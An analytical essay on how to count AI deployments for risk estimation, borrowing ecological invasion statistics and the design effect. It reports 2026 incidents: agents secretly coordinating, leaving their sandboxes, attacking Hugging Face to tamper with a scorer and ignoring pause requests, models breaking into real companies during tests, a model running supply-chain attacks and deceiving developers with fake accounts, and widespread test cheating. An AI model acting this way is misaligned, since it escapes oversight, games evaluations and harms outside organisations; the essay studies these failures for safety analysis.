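Two months before the Navier–Stokes result, agents had already cooperated in large numbers without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had its own task and sandbox, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another and, later, to reach the internet. Some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large repository of AI models.

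METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety organisation Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company accepted METR's figure for the attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

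Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings for Redwood in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents were mostly trying to pass their test. They had quickly worked out how to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check for this and reject their answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

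OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents with different tasks pooled their work and computing power. Some looked for weaknesses, others handled communication, and a few set aside their own tasks to work on things that might help the rest. They sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". They also got in one another's way, and one group ignored requests to pause.

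Crawley and Tanaka cite the incident as a case of recruitment, in which agents that were already running joined a population. The population grew from one agent's first message on 8 July to more than 50 agents within a few hours and about 1,200 within days, by drawing in agents that OpenAI had launched and was paying for. It did not establish itself, in the sense of sustaining itself without its operator, because the agents depended on an evaluation that OpenAI could end. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July.

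The counts cover only part of what happened, because the investigators' data came almost entirely from 7 to 13 July. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had used such message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

### Seven hundred introductions or one?

Someone who counts instances could argue for 700 introductions, because each of these agents had a separate task and its own chain of reasoning, and each joined the attack. About 500 others used the message board without joining, so taking part was not automatic. We can't tell from the totals whether those 500 declined, were busy with something else or never learned of the attack.

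If 700 is the numerator, the right denominator is still unclear. Among agents that used the board, the rate is 700 out of 1,200, or 58%. But Redwood Research notes that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on 8 July. If there were at least 20,000, the rate is at most 3.5%. Neither figure would be a sensible base rate for Anthropic's 30,000 agents, which had different work and no reason to guard against this scorer.

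The bigger difficulty is that the agents influenced one another. After one of them found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. That many agents probably didn't discover it separately, so it would be misleading to treat them as 700 independent cases.

Ecologists would probably record one introduction of 700 individuals. The agents on the message board had the same operator and the same kind of task, and they joined a group that was already active, like the later tahr that Forsyth and Duncan counted together with the earlier ones.

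This seems the better description of the attack, with two qualifications. First, agents that never touched Hugging Face's systems may still have posted discoveries that the attackers used, in which case the relevant group had up to 1,200 members. Second, the agents ran on more than one model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and an unreleased internal model for most of the rest. Someone who counts trained models would therefore record two introductions, while an ecologist who counts groups would record one.

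The tens of thousands of other agents still matter when only one introduction is counted. The board the investigators studied began with a message from one agent that had decided its task had no legitimate solution. Suppose each agent had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of starting such a board. The chance that at least one would do so is about 1% with 100 agents and about 86% with 20,000. The instance is the right unit for estimating this chance, because one agent is enough to start a board.

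Even so, independence is doubtful at this first stage. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents were stuck in the same way at the same time, so if one had not started a board, another might well have. Agents can also fail alike without communicating, because they share weights.

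### Propagules and species

The general objection to counting instances is that each one corresponds to a *propagule*, one of the individual organisms that make up an introduction, rather than a species. Multiplying the tens rule's 1% by Anthropic's 30,000 agents to get 300 catastrophes would apply a per-species rate to individuals.

An analyst might repair the calculation by finding a lower rate that applies to an instance, but not by dividing the rate per model by the number of instances. Multiplying the result by that same number gives the rate per model again.

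This objection rules out the multiplication, but it does not justify ignoring population size. The tens rule averages over species that people introduced in numbers ranging from a single pair to many thousands, so its rate already reflects typical numbers for plants and animals. If AI models run in much larger numbers, and numbers affect the outcome, a rate from the ecological record needs adjusting before it is applied to a model.

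How much to adjust the rule's 10% chance of establishment depends on how the size of an introduction affects its success. Suppose that the typical introduction behind that figure involved 100 individuals, and that an AI model runs as a million instances. If each individual succeeded or failed independently, the chance would rise to near certainty. Records of bird releases suggest a much smaller effect. Between the smallest releases and those of several hundred birds, the odds of success rose by a factor of roughly 1.7 for each tenfold increase in numbers. If that trend continued up to a million individuals, the chance would be about 48%.

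The 48% is unsuitable as a forecast because the largest bird releases did no better than the medium ones, and a million is far beyond most of the data. The same species-level rate and number of instances can give 48% or near certainty, depending on how far the individuals count as separate chances. The result could also be close to zero if there were a strong Allee effect and the million instances ran in groups that were all below the critical size.

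Ecologists can already adjust for the number of individuals in each introduction by including it as a variable in their mixed models, while still counting introductions. An analyst of AI systems could do the same by counting trained models, or groups of cooperating agents, and recording how many instances each involves.

An analyst would still have to decide which instances to include. For a single harmful act, it makes sense to count every instance that could carry it out. For growth through cooperation, a group should include only agents that can reach one another. OpenAI let its Navier–Stokes agents communicate within their groups, but it also used another system to pass useful results between groups. In the July tests it intended no communication, so an analyst who relied on the company's plans would have set *N* at 1 for a group that grew to about 1,200 agents.

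## The case for counting deployment environments

Much of what agents can do depends on where they run, including whether they can reach one another, as those in the July tests did. If a copy of Quill 2 took a reckless shortcut at the bank, the bank's limits and checks would probably contain the damage, but the same shortcut at the marketing firm could cost a lot of money before anyone noticed. Counting Quill 2 as one introduction gives both firms the same probability of harm.

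Ecologists define an introduction by the place as well as the organism. Wild rabbits, for example, are native to Spain but introduced in Australia. Applying an invasion rate to AI therefore requires some equivalent of the place, and the deployment environment is the obvious candidate.

### Places, species and numbers

The skylark's mixed record suggested that the place matters, but nine sites are too few to show which features of a place matter. A 2019 study in *Nature* drew on more than 4,000 bird introductions worldwide. The study examined possible causes at three levels: the location, the species and the introduction event, which includes the number of birds released. It estimated their effects together in a hierarchical model, which is closely related to the mixed models that adjust for species and site.

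The paper's conclusion, stated in its title, is that location-level processes drive establishment. One of its authors explained in The Conversation that features of the environment mattered most, particularly human impacts such as the number of other groups of alien species already there.

This seems to conflict with Wang and Liu's finding that propagule pressure had the largest effect of the variables they tested, but their analysis could not have shown how much places matter. They compared 688 species using each one's average success rate across every place people took it, and that averaging removes most of the differences between places.

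The *Nature* result also depends on which introductions people happened to make. If they had released birds only on temperate islands with similar farmland, location would have explained very little. A place with many alien species may be easy to invade, perhaps because people have cleared the native forest, or people may have kept introducing species there. Telling these explanations apart requires good records of those introductions, and Moulton and Cropper have pointed out that the recorded numbers of birds are often misleading.

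### Three bacteria in fifteen communities

In an experiment, researchers decide which organism goes where. In *Impact of timing on the invasion of synthetic bacterial communities*, Dooley, Henry and Bergelson (2024) introduced each of three bacterial strains into each of 15 communities assembled from 48 other strains that live on the leaves of a small wild plant. They added the invader at the start, a day later or a week later, and ran each combination three times. This gave nine trials of each strain in each community, although a few produced no result. They counted an invasion as successful if the invader persisted in the community.

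| Invading strain | Starting dose, as a share of the community | Trials in which it persisted |
|---|---|---|
| *Xanthomonas campestris* | 0.1% | 49 of 127 (39%) |
| *Pseudomonas poae* | 10% | 37 of 135 (27%) |
| *Pseudomonas viridiflava* | 10% | 8 of 135 (6%) |

The communities differed at least as much. Invaders persisted in 54% of trials in three communities that had started with eight strains each, but never in two that had started with 24 and 48. Someone who knew only that the invader was *Xanthomonas* would have predicted 39% for every community, including the two where no invader persisted.

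Strain and community mattered about equally by one simple measure, the standard deviation of the success rates, which is about 17 percentage points across the strains and 19 across the communities. But the researchers' choices influenced both figures. They set each strain's dose so that it would sometimes persist and sometimes fail, which probably made the strains look more alike, and they picked communities that were as different as possible. Because of these choices, the 39%, 27% and 6% are not reliable as natural base rates. The experiment does show that one strain at one dose can persist in some communities and die out in others.

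Some effects seemed to depend on the particular combination. *P. poae* did better in communities with one close relative and worse in those with another, though these associations were only marginally significant.

Invaders that failed to persist could also change the community. In half of the failed invasions, it lost at least one of its own members. Similarly, in the AI incidents of 2026, models did damage in places where they never established themselves.

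### Four developers and one testing company

Between late July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Irregular, a company that checks models for security risks before their release, was the testing partner in all four cases. In the exercises, a model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI say the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a live connection. The models mostly treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

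The companies' statements show a shared setting more clearly for some of these cases than for others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. Four of the six involved the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the same real company, whose web domain happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

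OpenAI (2026) reports that its model also entered a real website that shared the fictional target's name. Irregular, the testing company, told OpenAI about related incidents at other labs "from the same testing environment". Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that different models mistook one real domain for the target and that several customers were involved. The OpenAI case and Anthropic's four runs therefore almost certainly shared a setting.

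The evidence for Meta is less direct. According to The News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". This establishes a shared supplier, but we have only Irregular's word for a shared setting. Irregular told Reuters that the problem was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*.

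Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular again called it the same issue, not "a materially separate incident", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. But Irregular's report describes only the matching domain and one other site with a similar name. Gemini reached three companies, so at least one of its runs seems to have gone to a site the report doesn't describe.

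Anthropic's two remaining incidents fit least well. The company says that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, whereas Irregular traces all the disclosures to a single scenario. The two statements conflict as written, possibly because Irregular's report deals mainly with the matching domain. By Anthropic's account, its incidents shared the mistaken internet connection but not the exercise.

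The number of failures therefore depends on what one means by a setting, as well as on the choice between settings and other units.

| Unit | Number of failures in these disclosures |
|---|---|
| Testing company with an unintended internet connection | 1 |
| Test scenario, by Anthropic's account | at least 3 |
| Developer | 4 |
| Trained model | at least 6 |
| Test run | at least 11 |

The six models include three of Anthropic's and at least one from each of the other developers. The 11 runs include Anthropic's six, three of Google's, and at least one each from OpenAI and Meta.

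Public registers of AI incidents tend to separate the cases by developer. The OECD's monitor covers Anthropic's three incidents in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), and Meta's in another, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). The AI Incident Database also lists Meta's case as a separate incident, on a page named *Muse Spark 1.1* after the Meta model reportedly involved. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, objects to reading the events this way. She argues that the story is about managing suppliers, because the events trace to one misconfigured test environment. It would be about what the models can do if four labs had independently lost control of four models.

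### What a count by model would miss

A fault in a shared setting is a *common cause*, meaning that it can make several systems fail together even if they have nothing else in common. An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose 5% of testing companies have an unintended internet connection, and a developer whose models go through such a company has a 50% chance of an incident. If four developers use four different testing companies, the chance that all four have an incident is

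(0.05 × 0.5)^4 ≈ 1 in 2.6 million

If they all use the same company, the chance is

0.05 × 0.5^4 ≈ 1 in 320

On average, 0.1 developers have an incident whether or not they share a supplier, but sharing one makes incidents much more likely to happen together. An analyst who saw four incidents and assumed they were independent would greatly overestimate how dangerous the models were.

The shared setting also helped the companies find the cases. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident with OpenAI's models. There was reason to check another developer's models because the fault was in the setting rather than in Claude's weights.

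Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public products, which were absent when it ran these models, would have blocked what the models did. If so, the same weights were dangerous in one setting and would have been safe in another. But this is the company's judgement, not an experimental result, and everyone selling AI models has a reason to blame the setting. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and Xinhua reports that Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misalignment at all.

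The similar failures of models from four developers are more persuasive evidence, because they do not depend on any company's opinion of its own model. But a fault shared by all leading models would produce the same pattern. Irregular says most of the models found the real site easy to break into because it lacked several common security measures. Properly isolated tests cannot settle the matter, because a model that cannot reach a real company has no chance to attack one.

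### Same setting, different behaviour

A count by setting also misses differences between models, which responded differently once they saw signs that the systems were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but, after reasoning about it, went back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased Anthropic research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and Google says Gemini also stopped in all three of its runs.

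Anthropic warns against reading too much into the differences between its models, which worked on different scenarios. The contrast between Opus 4.7 and Gemini would be more informative if Irregular is right that both were given the same scenario. Someone who knew only the setting could have predicted that models might enter real systems, but not which models would stop.

A faulty environment also rarely produced an incident. Irregular puts the frequency at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At that rate, an environment that runs ten million agents a year poses a greater risk than an otherwise identical one that runs ten, so a count of environments also needs to include the number of runs in each.

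### Nobody has a list of settings

Ecologists can at least name the places where species are introduced. The bird atlas that Dyer and colleagues compiled covers 230 countries and administrative areas, and although its records of failed introductions are incomplete, new countries rarely appear. But a company creates a new AI setting whenever it connects a model to another set of tools, and it usually has no reason to tell anyone.

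In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth cybersecurity incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had missed a set of test sessions in its first review, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. If a developer with stored transcripts can overlook some of its own test sessions, outsiders are unlikely to be able to list every bank, hospital and marketing firm that runs agents.

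Some failures also go uncounted. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's original disclosure had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular declined in August to say whether other clients were affected. Google's confirmation came six weeks later. Leaving out undetected harm makes the rate too low, while leaving out harmless settings makes it too high, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

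An analyst would also have to decide when a changed setting becomes a new one. Suppose the marketing firm gives its agents access to the payroll in March and starts reading the logs in June. That could count as one setting for the year, or three. The weed catalogue uses a five-year cutoff for a similar problem. For AI, a rule could count a new setting whenever agents gain network access or spending powers, or whenever monitoring changes. That rule would also be a convention, and under it busy firms might have a new setting every week.

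A test environment can change without anyone editing it. Irregular points out that somebody can register a web domain matching a fictional company's name after the testers have designed the exercise. That may not have happened here, since Irregular also attributes the matching name to human oversight and says the real domain was not widely known. Woodward, an outside expert quoted in The Record, said these accounts imply three different causes, only one of which could have operated in this test.

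A written description may not match the setting either. Anthropic and OpenAI believed these tests had no internet access, so a census compiled in June from the developers' documents would have listed the tests among the isolated settings, where an analyst would have expected the least trouble.

Finally, one setting can hold several models. If the marketing firm replaces Quill 2 with a much more capable model and keeps the same tools and permissions, counting settings adds no introduction. That would be a serious omission, since the old model may not have been able to do anything dangerous with those tools. Models in one setting can also affect one another. For example, OpenAI reported that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, one of its models used something that another developer's agent had left exposed.

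### Counting each model in each setting

A compromise is to count every combination of a trained model and a setting. Replacing Quill 2 at the marketing firm would then add an introduction, and so would giving Quill 2 to a new customer. Ecologists do something similar when they list each species at each site, as Moulton and Cropper did with their 170 combinations.

The mixed model for birds had one adjustment for the species and another for the site. For pairs, it needs a third:

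log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u* + *v* + *w*

Here *p* is the probability of harm in one trial, *a* sets the average, *u* is the effect of the AI model, and *v* is the effect of the setting. The new term, *w*, is the effect of the particular combination. It would cover a model that uses most tools safely but handles one payment system badly, much as *P. poae* seemed to do unusually well or badly beside particular relatives. Separating *w* from chance requires several trials of the same pair. The bacterial experiment was designed to have nine, but most bird introductions were tried only once or twice.

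Testing companies could supply suitable data. Irregular says it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's deployment, using the new model and at least one other for comparison. If several models were run on the same set of scenarios, statisticians could use the results to estimate *u* and *v* for minor failures such as leaving the test environment. They would still need to show that these failures predict catastrophic ones. Tests in which a model is told to attack a network may also be a poor guide to how it behaves when a bank uses it to read contracts.

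Counting pairs also requires better records than most tests seem to leave. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October 2026, suggests that customers ask a testing company whether, if it discovered a faulty configuration three months later, it could identify which customers' runs had used it. To do so, the company would need to have recorded the version and configuration of each test, who approved it and what changed. An analyst who wanted to count pairs outside testing would need much the same information from every company that runs agents.

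Counting pairs of model and setting does not justify using the borrowed 1%. If each of the 300 settings in the invented example used three models, there would be 900 pairs and nine expected harmful cases, but the tens rule does not give a rate for one species in one place. The pairs are also not independent. The Irregular disclosures involve at least six combinations of model and scenario, all of which depended on an unintended internet connection. Treating them as six separate pieces of evidence would repeat the mistake of counting six models, unless the analysis also adjusted for the shared setting.

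All copies of one model in one setting count as the same pair of model and setting. Anthropic's four runs of Opus 4.7 seem to support grouping copies this way, since all four reached the same company and none stopped on realising that it was real. But according to Irregular, models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, so copies with the same weights, given the same exercise, did not necessarily do the same thing.

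## How far copies of one model fail together

Copies of one model therefore fall between independent trials and a single trial repeated. To decide how many introductions a million instances should count as, an analyst needs to measure how strongly the copies' failures are correlated.

Copies of one model can have a *common cause failure* because of a shared setting, their weights, or what they read.

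The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a few models now underpin products in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. Only the developer can remove such a fault from the weights, though a customer can switch to another model.

Copies in different companies may also read the same web page or receive the same update at the same time. If the page contains hidden text telling agents to hand over passwords, every copy that reads it is exposed to the same attack. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one hostile prompt or unfamiliar situation could make all the agents in a system fail at once if they run on the same base model. The agents don't need to cooperate or exchange messages for this to happen.

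A shared setting can cause trouble through a vague instruction as well as an open connection like the one in Irregular's tests. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. According to OpenAI, the institute considers this a possible contributing cause of the incident that followed.

These causes often work together. Hidden text on a web page does harm only if the model's weights incline it to obey the text and the setting gives it something to hand over. An investigator may therefore find no single cause when fifty copies fail in the same way.

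### The design effect

Statisticians measure how alike the outcomes within a group are with the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho). It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

ρ = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

Researchers already calculate ρ for repeated runs of AI agents, but they group the runs in different ways. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) groups them by task, so ρ is high if some tasks are much harder than others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) groups them by how the agent is configured, so ρ is high if some configurations reliably score better. It also warns against pooling scores across tasks, because differences between tasks would then look like differences between configurations. When the choice is between counting releases and counting instances, each group should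 contain the copies of one trained model.

When the outcome is simply failure or no failure, the formula becomes

ρ = *V* / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the average failure rate over all models and *V* is the variance of the models' own rates around that average. If every model has the same rate, *V* and ρ are both zero. If some models always fail and the others never do, ρ is 1.

Suppose *m* copies of one model run. If they are independent, the variance of the number of failures is *mp*(1 − *p*). If they are correlated, each copy also has a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*) with each of the *m* − 1 others, and the variance becomes

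*mp*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The last factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of copies by it gives the *effective number*, which is the number of independent copies that would tell us as much about the average failure rate:

effective number = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 copies and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 100.9 and the effective number is about 9.9. Even a ρ of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small test, reduces the effective number to about 91. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a ρ of 0.1 even a million copies of one model count as only about ten.

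### A separate failure rate for each model

The design effect describes the spread of the number of failures but does not give the chance of at least one. For that we need to assume how failure rates vary between models. The *beta-binomial model* assumes that each model's rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that copies then fail independently at their own model's rate. For an average rate *p* and a correlation ρ, the curve has two parameters,

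*a* = *p*(1 − ρ)/ρ and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/ρ

and the chance that none of *m* copies fails is

*b*/(*a* + *b*) × (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*b* + *m* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *m* − 1)

With *p* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, *a* is 0.09 and *b* is 8.91. The first factor is 0.99, the chance that one copy does not fail. The second is 0.991 and the hundredth is about 0.9992. The factors rise because each copy that does not fail makes it more likely that this model is one of the safer ones.

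The table gives the results for 1,000 copies of one model at an average failure rate of 1%.

| ρ | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Average number when there is at least one | Chance that at least 500 fail | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.996% | 10 | practically 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 35% | about 29 | about 0.005% | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | about 7% | about 140 | about 0.7% | 2 |
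| 1 | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 1 |

The expected number of failures is ten in every row, but the failures are spread across models very differently. If ρ is 0, almost every model produces roughly ten failures among its thousand copies, whereas if ρ is 1, 99 models in a hundred produce none and all thousand copies of the other fail. A bank that can repair ten botched files but could not survive 500 should want a low correlation. If one failure anywhere would be catastrophic, a high correlation is better, because it concentrates the same expected number of failures in fewer models.

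The effective number applies only to estimating the average rate. Using it in the formula for the chance of at least one harmful case would give the wrong result. Ten independent copies with a 1% failure rate have a 9.6% chance of at least one failure, but the table gives 35% for a thousand copies at ρ = 0.1, which is the chance for about 43 independent copies.

The 35% also depends on the beta curve. If about 9% of models failed in 11% of their runs and the rest never failed, the average would still be 1% and ρ would still be about 0.1, but the chance of at least one failure among a thousand copies would fall to 9%. If instead one model in 900 failed in 95% of its runs and the others failed in 0.9%, the average and ρ would again be about the same, but the chance would be above 99.9%. Someone who knows only the average rate and the correlation therefore knows much less about the chance of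 a first failure than the table suggests.

Suppose the million instances in the opening example are split equally among the 26 releases, and each instance has a 1% chance of doing harm. Under the beta-binomial model, the probability of at least one harmful case is practically 100% at a correlation of ρ = 0.1 and about 94% at ρ = 0.5. It falls to 23%, the figure found by counting releases, only at ρ = 1. With this many copies, correlation has to be almost perfect before counting releases gives about the right answer.

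### What a thousand test runs are worth

Correlation also affects what developers learn from testing. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand runs of one model give about as much information on the average rate across models as one run each of ten different models. Running 100 models ten times each would give a better estimate of that average, with a design effect of 1.9 and an effective number of about 526 runs.

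The bank wants to know only about Quill 2, and a thousand runs of Quill 2 are very informative about that. If none of them fails, the expected failure rate of Quill 2 under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1 falls from 1% to about 0.009%, and the chance of at least one failure in the next thousand runs falls from 35% to about 6%. Each run is a good guide to the next because runs of the same model are correlated, which is also why they are a poor sample of all models.

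This reassurance holds only if the next thousand runs resemble the tests. If the tests took place on an isolated network and the bank connects its agents to the internet, the failure rate may change for all the copies at once, and the bank could not have predicted that change from a thousand clean runs on the isolated network.

### One behaviour in three models

We do not know ρ for catastrophic failures, because there have not been any. For lesser misbehaviour, running several models through the same test can give a rough value. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI used simulated security exercises to see whether the model would attack software outside the permitted targets through a supply-chain attack, which means slipping harmful code into projects that others rely on.

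According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented people to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

As an illustration, take Astra and Sol as the whole population of models. Their average rate is 17.75%, and each is 11.45 percentage points away from it, so

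ρ = 0.1145² / (0.1775 × 0.8225) ≈ 0.09

This value is close to the 0.1 in the table, but the agreement is weak evidence because two models are too few to estimate the spread of a population reliably. Adding GPT-5.5, which has a rate of zero, raises ρ to about 0.15. Treating Astra and Sol as a sample from a larger population, which is more realistic, would roughly double the value for those two alone.

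The result also depends on how the test was set up. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. When it rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The other two models never asked. An automatic reply that plainly refused permission might have lowered Astra's rate and narrowed the gap between the models.

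All the models faced the same kind of simulation, so the calculation measures only differences between models. A flaw in the simulation that made every model more likely to attack would raise the average rate without necessarily raising ρ. To measure the effect of shared settings, AISI would need to run each model in many settings, much as ecologists need records of one species at many sites.

The correlation is much lower for cheating. AISI also recorded how often five models took shortcuts or broke the rules in security exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The same arithmetic gives a ρ of about 0.005, and some of the small spread between the rates is probably chance. With that ρ, a thousand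 copies would have an effective number of about 167.

GPT-5.5 cheated nearly as often as GPT-5.6 Sol but never completed a supply-chain attack, so an analyst cannot measure ρ once for a set of models and reuse it for every kind of failure. Knowing which model was running helps very little in predicting cheating, for which the instance is a reasonable unit, but it helps a good deal more in predicting supply-chain attacks. Even Astra did not complete an attack in about 71% of runs, so identical weights were far from ensuring identical outcomes.

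### Separately trained models make similar mistakes

The calculations so far allow for similarity between copies of one model but treat different models as independent. Several studies have tested whether different models are independent, mostly with exam questions, because these have known answers and researchers can give them to hundreds of models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on a Stanford University leaderboard. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the Stanford questions, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have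 ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing.

Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions but only 2.2 on the Stanford questions. Sharing a basic architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions. On the Stanford questions, raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5 points, more than sharing a developer did. In both collections, more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after allowing for which developer had made each model.

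Product names may be a poor guide to whether two models are related. A Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. An analyst who relied on names would have counted the two models as unrelated introductions.

How often two models choose the same wrong answer doesn't quite measure how far they fail together, because it leaves out how often one is right when the other is wrong, which matters more for ρ. Guessing is also too low a baseline, because exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting, and two students who had never met would often pick the same one.

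Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with part of this by adjusting for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If *c* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, the basic score is

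(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. When both models are equally accurate and we record only right or wrong, this score equals the ordinary correlation between their errors, so it is easier to compare with ρ. Goel and colleagues refined it by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gave to every option.

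They applied the refined score to 130 models, sorted into five bands by accuracy. Within each band, they compared models only with those from other developers, so that similarities among one company's models would not inflate the result. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the trend does not seem to come from strong models missing only the hardest questions. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions.

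Models' errors seem even more alike in forecasting, but this is weak evidence that they share a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found that the errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. The study defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Under that definition, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they had in common was not knowing the outcomes. There are also signs that the models had seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

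If separate models do have correlated failures, counting releases overstates the evidence too. If the correlation between any two of the 26 releases were 0.2, for example, the design effect would be 6 and the effective number of releases would be about 4.3. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is. It recommends measuring how the models behave and checking those measurements against the failure that matters. Nobody can carry out that check for a catastrophe, and models that choose the same wrong answer in a chemistry exam may not have the same tendency to deceive their users.

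### Independently written programs

In the 1970s, some software engineers proposed addressing this problem with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if different teams make different mistakes.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence system from the same specification, without consulting one another. When the researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

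Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems to write programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the original entry test of 200 cases. Those 48 programs then ran on a million new inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

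Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Many of the coincident failures in the earlier experiment also came from geometric calculations. The students in that experiment shared no weights with the agents, but both groups worked from the same specification, and some of its requirements were easy to get wrong.

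Varying the agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of those from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed mistakes made by only one program in a group, but not those shared by most of the group.

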